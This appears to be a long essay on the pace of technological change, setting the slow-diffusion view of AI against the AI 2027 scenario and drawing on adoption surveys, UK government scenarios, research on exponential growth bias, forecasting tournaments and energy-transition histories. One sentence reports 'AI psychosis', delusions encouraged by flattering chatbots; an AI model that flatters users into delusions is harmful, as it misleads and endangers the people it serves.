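- adaptation, when people and institutions reorganise around the technology.

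Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a better language model is invention. The next steps are turning the model into a legal research tool and then persuading law firms to use it widely. Adaptation would come after that, perhaps when firms hire fewer junior lawyers or stop billing by the hour. By this account, most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, and a few are products.

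In O'Reilly's summary of the argument, the later stages determine how fast change happens because they depend on budgets, infrastructure, regulation and how quickly people can change their habits. As a made-up example, suppose a technology needs six months for invention, a year for products, five years for adoption and ten for adaptation, and each stage starts only when the previous one ends. The total is 16.5 years, and making invention instantaneous would save only six months. According to the slides, which also emphasise a big gap between models and products, buyers cannot tell from tests of a model whether a product is useful.

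A planner who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change society slowly should still expect surprises within five years, though probably not a new kind of economy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which eventually changed nearly everything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that social effects emerge from how people and a technology interact, so even the effects of today's models are hard to predict three to five years ahead. AI companions and "AI psychosis", delusions that a flattering chatbot encourages, surprised most observers. The widespread election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen.

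### How each side answers the other

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make calculations about its limits "moot". Because that range extends to 10 years, even this forecast did not guarantee a dramatic change within five years of when it was written.

A better answer, from the scenario, is that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the company that built the technology to adopt it. Slow adoption by law firms wouldn't slow the loop down. In the scenario's early 2027, only about 250 people officially know what OpenBrain's best model can do, 200 of them staff and 50 government officials.

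*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's position, says they regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as incoherent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and they expect that controlling it will become a growing part of most jobs.

METR's findings support the fast side on the first half of this dispute, because research at Anthropic seems to have sped up without the rest of the economy having to change first, but the second half is still open. Very capable AI could shorten some delays, especially those caused by people not knowing how to use it, since it could teach them or set itself up. Intelligence helps less when the delay comes from a court, a building site or a patient who has to be observed for a year. Even in the scenario, where superintelligence invents new medicines every week, they still pass through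 the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

### Adoption at the end of 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 16% of employees said they use AI at work daily, and 53% at least a few times a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as in the previous survey.

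These numbers fit the slow view. Tens of millions of people have tried AI, but far fewer organise their working day around it, and it has had little noticeable effect on the economy as a whole. Individuals have moved faster than organisations, since a person can start using a chatbot without going through a procurement department. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

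The figures are also consistent with the early stage of exponential growth, because a quantity that doubles from a small base adds little to the total at first. Suppose AI accounts for 0.2 points (an invented figure) of the 2.1% productivity growth, and everything else keeps contributing 1.9 points. The table shows total growth if AI's contribution rises by 0.1 points each year, doubles each year or quadruples each year.

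| Year | Rises by 0.1 point | Doubles | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 2028 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| 2029 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 14.7% |

In 2028 the first two paths are still only 0.4 points apart, a gap that ordinary swings in productivity could easily hide. Only the fastest path would be obvious by then. The 2.1% is at the low end of the range for the past two years, which is mild evidence that AI has not yet had a large effect.

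The share of companies reporting any effect stayed flat at 37%. This is the hardest figure for people who expect fast change to explain, because it was tracked over time and did not rise. But it counts companies however small the effect, so it would still be 37% if every one of them had gone from saving 1% of its costs to saving 10%.

### What 2028 could settle

The next table shows where each share would be in late 2028 if it followed an S-curve, with its odds doubling every three years (the slow case) or every year.

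| Measure | Late 2026 | Late 2028, slow | Late 2028, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI | 25% | 35% | 57% |
| Employees using it daily | 16% | 23% | 43% |
| Companies reporting any effect on profit | 37% | 48% | 70% |

Gaps of 20 to 22 points between the slow and fast cases are large enough for surveys to detect. Daily use is probably the most informative of the three measures, because a business can count as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with a chatbot. High adoption would not prove structural change, since people could use AI every day and still do much the same jobs. A planner would also want to track hiring for work that AI can do.

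The route in AI 2027 is harder to test this way. Its most capable systems stay inside one company for much of 2027, so adoption surveys could show slow uptake until shortly before society changed dramatically. But the scenario also makes checkable claims about 2028, such as unprecedented economic growth and a million robots a month by December. If those predictions fail, its dates for social change are wrong, even if its dates for AI research are right.

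Capability and adoption would provide the most useful evidence if considered together. If AI can do nearly all white-collar work by the end of 2027, and daily use is still around 23% a year later, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow will have passed a severe test. If adoption jumps within months of such a system's release, the old limits on the speed of adoption did not apply to it. If capability stalls first, we would learn little from either the capability result or the adoption result about the other side's main claim.

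### Britain's scenarios for 2030, three years on

The British government has tried to plan for both possibilities. In 2023, the Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios for 2030 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five major uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and imagined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

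The office published these scenarios in April 2025. They were meant to cover the period to 2030, but the office replaced them after only fourteen months, in June 2026.

In the revision, the office kept its five uncertainties because it decided they still covered the main issues, but it entirely rewrote the research behind them. METR's time horizons had grown from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a competitive model trained at a fraction of Western costs, and the US government had shifted its focus from safety towards growth.

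The office's first set of questions treated job losses as part of adoption. The new set makes them a sixth uncertainty, so that planners do not confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to their work, a distinction that bears directly on the dispute over diffusion. The office also describes what AI can do relative to people by 2030, instead of tracking particular models that would soon be out of date.

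| Scenario | AI progress | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Job losses in certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Many new roles, people still involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job losses, people excluded from most tasks |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Widespread job losses |

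The office gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any response by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each future. AI is about equally capable in the middle two scenarios, but working life differs greatly between them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that capability alone does not determine social effects. In Open Frontier, progress slows, but cheap and widely available models still spread far enough by 2030 to put many people out of work, which is a reason not to take comfort from the slow view.

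## How well forecasters judge the pace of change

The Government Office for Science gave no probabilities for its five AI scenarios, so nobody can score them in 2030. Other forecasters have made numerical forecasts, and psychologists have tested how people extend a growing series.

### Exponential growth in the laboratory

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, one number per year, and asked them to predict a later value. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years after the last number shown, the series reaches about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

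The answers fitted a simple formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b a year, people answered as if the factor were

α · e^(βb)

where α is a general willingness to name large numbers and β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the typical β from the 1975 experiments as about 0.20 for tables of numbers and 0.04 for graphs. With α at 1, a person who uses a fifth of the exponent multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.7 and predicts about 400. A straight line through the last two numbers gives about 600, so intuition did no better than a ruler.

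Something that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, but a planner with the same β, who uses only a fifth of the exponent, would expect it to double. This comparison is rough because most of the laboratory series grew faster than anything a planner is likely to see, and the participants had to answer quickly and by intuition.

Students underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve. For the slowest-growing series, the right answer was about 8,100, but a formula fitted to the students' answers gives typical estimates of about 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which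 shrink when more numbers cover the same period. If so, a company that switches from annual to monthly figures may underestimate the same growth more.

Students forecast growth much better when the series was inverted, so that growth appeared as decline. Rising prices, for example, can be shown as the falling number of litres of petrol that a dollar buys. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave falling series to 35 students, the median student's forecasts reflected a little over half of the exponent, and the best quarter got the answers right. Students who had to say when a series would reach a given level did better still.

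Doubling times also help people judge exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment in March 2020 with 227 Swiss university students, split into groups of 111 and 116. One group saw growth rates and the other saw doubling times, and the bias was much smaller with doubling times. A question from a related study, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, shows why. A country has 974 infected people, and the number grows by 9% a day, or doubles every 8 days. How long until a million people are infected? Someone given the doubling time can count ten doublings and get 80 days, but few people could work that out in their heads from the 9% rate.

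The choice of axis also affects how accurate forecasts are. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the pandemic. They underestimated most on ordinary axes and at later stages of the epidemic, and came much closer on logarithmic axes. A calculator can fix arithmetic mistakes but not a misunderstanding of how growth works, a distinction Cordes, Foltice and Langer draw in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. Their participants also strongly overrated their own accuracy, so the people who most need help may not look for it.

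### The bias in a pandemic and in household budgets

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

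The other two studies tried to correct it. In one, some participants first read three sentences warning that people tend to imagine steady growth and stating that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the total 15 days ahead. Participants who also had to write down an estimate for every third day before then gave final totals 2.7 times as high as participants who estimated only the final total. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing.

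Earlier experiments had found that extrapolating year by year did not help. The results probably differ because those participants had to work out the growth rate themselves, whereas the Americans were told it and each of their steps was exactly one doubling. People seem to apply a growth factor reasonably well once they have the right one.

But a forecaster could calculate exponential growth correctly and still be wrong. The United States had about 200,000 COVID-19 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have reached 6.4 million by the middle of April. The country did not count that many until September, because growth had slowed, partly because people stayed at home. Someone with strong exponential growth bias, who underestimates how quickly such growth compounds, might by accident have made a more accurate forecast.

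The bias is also related to how households handle money. American surveys in the 1970s and 1980s asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. An answer of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35% a year, rather than the obvious 20%, because the borrower repays monthly and so owes only about half the money on average. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with more of this bias borrowed more, saved less and gained more from financial advice. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, report from the same research that these households had lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to income. Stango and Zinman controlled for many household characteristics, but people who misjudge interest may also handle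 money badly for other reasons.

People tend to expect trends to slow down, whether it is growth or a fall in prices or sales. Psychologists call this trend damping. It is often reasonable for steep growth, because most fast growth eventually levels off. Trend damping generally works well for ordinary series and badly for the unusual ones that keep growing, such as solar power.

Professional forecasters have spreadsheets and weeks to think, so they should get the arithmetic right. They still have to decide whether a trend will continue.

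### Political experts three to five years out

Philip Tetlock's study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, followed 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They made about 28,000 forecasts over roughly two decades. In a typical forecast, an expert gave separate probabilities that something such as a country's growth rate or defence spending would stay about the same, go up or go down.

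The average expert in Tetlock's study did roughly as well as someone choosing at random. The experts he called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, did better than the "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea. Even the foxes barely beat simple rules such as "always predict no change" or "predict the recent rate of change". Forecasts were most accurate one year ahead, and accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years.

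Tetlock's result covers the range of a five-year plan, but people often read too much into it. He left out questions that were too easy, so the result doesn't show that nothing can be predicted five years ahead. It also doesn't show that experts expected too little change. Experts who score no better than chance could have expected too much change as well as too little, and many made both errors.

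Tetlock later helped run a much larger tournament, which was funded by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, from 2011 to 2015. It showed that organisers can find unusually good forecasters by scoring their predictions, and the best became known as superforecasters. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats extending these methods to long-range questions as an open problem. A superforecaster's record is therefore good evidence of accuracy up to a year ahead, but much weaker evidence of accuracy five years ahead.

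A later study by Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock had chosen these subjects because they change slowly and rarely, which gave long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

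The difference between the two subjects makes sense. A nuclear weapons programme takes many years and needs reactors or enrichment plants and trained staff, all of which a specialist can watch for. Borders can stay fixed for decades and then change in months. Forecasts about borders made in 1988 came shortly before the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up, all by the start of 1993. For a planner, whether a change has to pass through slow, visible stages first probably matters more than how many years ahead the question lies.

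### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

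Four of them were about what AI systems would achieve. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
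| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models contributed to all four results, so the surprises are not independent, and things with a 2.3% chance do happen occasionally. But forecasters had already made the same mistake, which makes bad luck an unconvincing excuse. From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. In the first round, forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress in his experiment, with results in "the far right tail" of what they thought possible.

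On climate technology, by contrast, the tournament's forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, about 60 times the actual amount.

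So the same people, in the same months, underestimated the pace of one technology and overestimated the pace of others. Part of the reason may be that a laboratory can train a better language model in months and release it to everyone at once, while a hydrogen plant needs finance, permits, builders and customers. In 2022, many more hydrogen plants had been announced than built. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

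Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Yet individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did no better than simply predicting no change or extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, possibly enough to beat a prediction of no change, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation.

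### Why simple rules are hard to beat

Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Forecasters are usually scored by squared error, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Suppose there are twenty questions about events that each have a true probability of 5%, and one of the events happens. The no-change rule, which gives 0% every time, has an average error of 0.05. A forecaster who gives the true probability every time gets 0.0475, which is only slightly better. A forecaster who says 15% every time gets 0.0575, which is worse than the no-change rule, even though 15% looks sensible and 0% is plainly wrong.

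Other questions were about slow-moving quantities, like energy demand. For these, the latest value is close to the answer, and the recent trend accounts for most of the remaining difference. Adjusting the trend for last week's news will make the forecast worse more often than better.

Averaging many forecasts removes some of this noise. If each person's error is part shared with everyone else and part their own, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

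shared² + own²/n

If the shared error is 3 units and the typical individual error is 4, one person misses by about 5 units (the square root of 9 + 16), and the average of a hundred people's forecasts misses by about 3. Adding another thousand forecasters would hardly help, because all of them share the remaining error. On AI, the shared error was large. Nearly everyone underestimated progress, as did the median forecast.

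Both simple rules fail badly when a trend breaks because they use only data from before the break. An average score hides this. A rule that is almost right on nineteen questions and wrong by a factor of ten on the twentieth will still have a very good typical result, but that won't help a company that built a new factory based on the twentieth forecast.

In principle, human judgment should help here, because people can know about a new invention or law before it affects the figures. Forecasters in the tournament mostly didn't use that advantage, or didn't have it. Some participants who expected the most expensive AI training runs of 2024 to cost less than $40 million argued that the cost had been stable at around $10 million for years, while others argued that the upward trend could not last. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, at a cost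 that its chief executive later put above $100 million. Almost nobody outside the company knew, so the forecasters were working from public data that was already out of date, and predicting slower growth than the trend made their forecasts worse.

Knowing about recent events made the experts' forecasts of air capture worse. The International Energy Agency had put global capture at about 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, so the no-change forecast was almost exactly right. The experts moved away from it because they knew about planned plants and new subsidies.

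A planner can start from the rules and require a specific reason for departing from them, such as a company ordering ten times as many chips. A general claim that things are speeding up isn't enough unless the speed-up already shows in the data, in which case extrapolation will include some of it.

### Have forecasters caught up with AI?

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were probably among the most optimistic people about the speed of AI progress.

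The first column of the table includes o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Latest value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
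| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

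This is a much better record than in 2022. The median forecast beat a no-change forecast on six of the seven questions, doing worse only on public concern, and it was nearly exact for two of the five test scores. The ranges were also about the right width, containing the answer 77% of the time on average, though only about a third of respondents gave usable ones.

The 2025 group had an easier task, however. They forecast one year ahead instead of almost three, and AI was already known to be improving fast on every test in the survey. They were also different people, recruited mainly from readers of the AI Digest, so the survey doesn't show that the superforecasters of 2022 had learned anything.

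A single event can move a forecast too far, as o3's announcement did. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, and Epoch AI's analyst admits that this jump led them to expect well over 50% by the end of the year. The respondents were still right to update, because the overcorrection was smaller than the original error.

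The survey's respondents made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey gave them a figure for OpenAI from August 2024 that was already out of date. Many seem to have extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times. Respondents also overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who think about AI all day assume that others will soon do so too.

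The respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have scored. Three related questions cannot show much, but the group showed no sign here of the accuracy it had on test scores. Epoch AI suggests that people do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

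It is too early to say how well forecasters did on 2026, because the questions in the AI Digest's new survey for this year still need final figures. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but its forecasters have since moved their dates earlier because of METR's study of Anthropic.

Superforecasters were the most sceptical about AI in 2022, but they now expect it to overtake them sooner than experts or the public do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey on when AI systems will forecast better than superforecasters did in a 2024 test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. As of May 2026, the best human forecasters still beat individual AI systems on live questions, but if recent trends continue in a straight line, AI will catch up between late 2026 and mid-2027.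 All three median forecasts are later than that. They may be right, since the last part of the gap could be the hardest to close, but forecasters in 2022 erred by expecting progress to be too slow.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would show sooner whether forecasters expect change to come too slowly or too quickly. A longer test would still be needed. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about risks to 2100, so short-run scores could not show whose long-run views to trust.

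### Amara's saying

People who discuss the pace of technology often quote a saying credited to Roy Amara, that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Amara was an engineer who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group in California, from the early 1970s. Writers usually quote the saying without a date or a publication, but the idea is older. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider printed a very similar remark, which he called a modern maxim, that people overestimate what they can get done in one year and underestimate what they can get done in five or ten.

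Amara's version gives no numbers, which makes it hard to refute. Five years can count as the short run if a technology has disappointed by then, or as the long run if it has surprised people.

The saying does describe what happens when someone forecasts a straight line and the technology follows an S-curve. In the earlier example, a technology starts with 1% of its market and doubles its odds every year. Suppose an enthusiastic forecaster expects it to gain 4 percentage points a year.

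| Year | Forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 13% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 24.4% |
| 7 | 29% | 56.4% |

The forecast is too high for the first four years and too low from the fifth onward. Participants in the study by Lammers and colleagues showed the same pattern, guessing too many cases for the early days and too few for the later ones.

But exponential growth bias alone explains only half of the saying, the underestimate. Someone who knows today's figure but underestimates the growth rate will forecast too low a figure for every future year, including the first. To forecast too high a figure at first, they must also expect a quick early gain, perhaps because a company has promised one.

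The scored forecasts don't fit the saying well. Hydrogen, air capture and driverless cars all disappointed in the short run, as the saying predicts. But AI test scores rose faster than people expected over both one year and three. In the 2025 survey, the outcome was above the median forecast on five of the seven questions, so Licklider's one-year version fails there too. Official solar projections were too low almost from the first year, and the forecast of a thousand American reactors was far too high even over a long run of 28 years.

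The "we" in the saying can also refer to different groups. Companies selling a technology tend to promise too much too soon, and agencies that project its growth may assume too little for decades. If both are wrong about the same technology, someone can quote the company to support the first half of the saying and the agency to support the second. A fair test needs the same people to forecast the same quantity at two dates.

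The 2022 tournament will provide a test of Amara's law, because its participants forecast the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air for both 2024 and 2030. The 2024 results fit the first half of the law, that people overestimate change in the short run. The second half, that people underestimate change in the long run, will hold only if hydrogen is cheaper in 2030 than participants forecast and air capture, which stood at 10,000 tonnes in 2024, exceeds their forecasts.

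## How often five years is enough

Most things change little in five years, so "no change" is a hard forecast to beat. Planners also need to know how often it fails badly. The table compares eight trends. The dates of the first signs are judgments, and "unfinished" means the structural change had not happened by late 2026.

| Case | Trend people could see | What sped it up | First sign to structural change | Fastest stretch |
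|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament and war | Arms spending, from 1933 | Deliberate policy | Under 7 years | 5 years (1933–38) |
| Fall of communist governments | Organised opposition in Poland, from 1980 | Threshold cascade | 9 years | Under 7 months (1989) |
| Remote work in American offices | Slow growth, from 1965 | Shock | 55 years | Under 3 months (2020) |
| Britain's exit from coal power | Coal's falling share, from 1990 | Deliberate policy | 26 years to fall below 10% | 4 years (2012–16) |
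| American nuclear power | Reactor orders, from 1966 | Nothing that lasted | Under 30 years to a fifth of electricity | 2 years, in reverse (orders, 1973–75) |
| Solar power worldwide | Growing capacity, from 2000 | Compounding | Unfinished after 26 years | 3 years (2022–25) |
| Driverless cars | Road tests, from 2015 | Nothing clear yet | Unfinished after 11 years | 2 years (2024–26) |
| AI models | Longer tasks, from 2019 | Compounding | Unfinished after 7 years | Under 3 years (since 2024) |

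Structural change did not come within five years of the first sign in any of the eight cases. A planner who noticed each trend immediately could have safely ignored it for a single five-year plan. But in the first four cases, most of the change happened within a span of five years or less, and a plan that began shortly before that span was soon useless.

If the fast stretch lasts d years, a five-year plan overlaps some of it if the plan begins within a span of 5 + d years, but contains all of it only if the plan begins within a span of 5 − d years. The fast stretch for British coal lasted four years, so any plan begun between 2007 and 2016 overlapped it, but only those begun between 2011 and 2012 contained all of it. A very fast change can therefore be split between two of an organisation's plans and look less dramatic in each.

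In the fast cases, people mostly used things they already had. East Germans needed no equipment to march, most American adults already had broadband at home, and British gas plants could produce more when coal became expensive. But Germany had to build its weapons, and its rearmament was the slowest of the four cases. In the unfinished cases, people still have to build something enormous or make it reliable enough to trust.

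The fast cases differ most in how far ahead their dates were known. Nobody could have looked up when the pandemic would start or when the Leipzig crowds would grow, whereas the legal deadlines for British coal plants were set years in advance.

### When the clock starts

The durations in the table depend heavily on the starting date. East Germany's revolution took 36 years counted from the 1953 revolt, but about nine weeks counted from the first placards outside St Nicholas Church.

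Energy researchers argued over this problem in 2016. In *How long will it take?*, Sovacool questioned the mainstream view that energy transitions take decades. In a working paper, *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016), he listed ten transitions that had gone from 1% to 25% of their market in 1 to 16 years. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet objected in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (2016) that historians usually measure to 50%, so stopping at 25% had halved the times. They doubled his figures, leaving out Brazil and Kuwait as not comparable.

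The last column of the table applies the S-curve that the critics themselves recommend. Going from 1% to 25% of a market multiplies the odds by 33, from 1:99 to 1:3. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies them by 99. Since the odds grow at a constant percentage rate on this curve, reaching 50% takes ln 99 / ln 33 = 1.31 times as long as reaching 25%, not twice as long.

| Transition | Years to 25%, Sovacool | Years to 50%, critics' doubling | Years to 50%, on an S-curve |
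|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-fuel cars, Brazil | 1 | – | 1.3 |
| Oil, Kuwait | 2 | – | 2.6 |
| Bottled-gas stoves, Indonesia | 3 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Combined heat and power, Denmark | 3 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Efficient office lighting, Sweden | 7 | 14 | 9.2 |
| Improved cookstoves, China | 8 | 16 | 10.5 |
| Natural gas, Netherlands | 10 | 20 | 13.1 |
| Nuclear power, France | 11 | 22 | 14.5 |
| Coal power, Ontario (falling) | 11 | 22 | 14.5 |
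| Air conditioning, United States | 16 | 32 | 21.0 |

Gas supplied less than 2% of the Netherlands' energy in 1959, when drillers found the giant Groningen field, and 50% in 1971. That took 12 years, close to the S-curve's estimate of 13 and far from the critics' 20. With the smaller correction, two of the eight transitions that the critics accepted for comparison still reach half their market within five years, while none does with the critics' correction.

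Their other objections are stronger. Brazil's figure counts sales of new cars, but energy use depends on all the cars on the road. Cars that run on any mix of petrol and ethanol made up 90% of Brazilian sales in 2009, but only 40% of registered cars in 2010. Ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Similarly, every new American car had a catalytic converter within a year of the rule that required them, but converters took ten years to reach 80% of the fleet.

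Grubler and colleagues also point out that measuring from the 1% mark leaves out most of a technology's formative phase, when people test and adapt it. For 16 energy technologies, that phase lasted 22 years on average, ending when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. Countries that adopt late can skip much of this work because others have done it. In most of the fast transitions, users also switched from one proven product to another and benefited immediately. Indonesia's government, for example, gave households a free stove, gas cylinder and first fill while cutting the kerosene subsidy.

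The critics' best evidence is a comparison of American and Soviet transport. The two countries had opposite economic systems, yet similar changes took similar times in both, and more complex changes took longer. The last column, calculated from the American figures, gives the most that the share could change in any five years on an S-curve of that length.

| Change | Years from 10% to 90%, United States | Years from 10% to 90%, Soviet Union | Largest five-year change |
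|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 | 13 | 43 points |
| Upgrading railway track | 26 | 27 | 21 points |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37, then 44 | 10 points |
| Building all transport networks | 80 | 80 | 7 points |

A change that takes more than a decade can therefore still ruin a five-year plan. A maker of steam locomotives whose five-year plan covered the middle of the switch would have seen steam's share of traffic fall from 71% to 29%. Someone planning for the whole transport system could safely have ignored the switch over any five-year period.

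Sovacool quotes the geographer Vaclav Smil as the main proponent of the view that energy transitions are slow. Smil calls them "prolonged affairs that take decades to accomplish". Oil reached a quarter of the world's energy in 1953, nine decades after the first commercial well in Pennsylvania. *Historical energy transitions* (Fouquet, 2016) found that even the fastest transition within a single sector took thirty years. But in the United States, oil grew from 2.4% of energy in 1900 to 24% in 1925, after a long period when little seemed to happen. Even at that pace, oil's share would have grown only from 10% to about 16% in five years.

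Sovacool concludes that both sides are partly right, and that much of the disagreement is about what and when to count. His example is Brazil's flex-fuel cars, whose rise took one year measured from the start of the national programme, more than twenty from the first flex-fuel car, and more than eighty from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. In *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, Sovacool and Geels answered the critics by asking analysts to specify which part of an energy system they mean, and at what scale.

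A planner, unlike a historian, asks only what could happen in the next five years, and can reasonably leave out the formative phase because much of it is usually over by the time a trend is visible. Size and complexity still matter. A stove maker in Indonesia needed to worry about a three-year transition, but a company selling oil worldwide did not. The dispute has since moved on, and Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025), in *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions*, take it as given that several such transitions are speeding up and ask what drives them.

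### Britain's exit from coal

Grubler and colleagues used England as an example of a slow transition, since it had pioneered coal and steam and gave them up later and more gradually than southern Europe. They were writing about coal in the whole economy, but coal's share of British electricity generation fell from 22% to 9% in the year their reply appeared.

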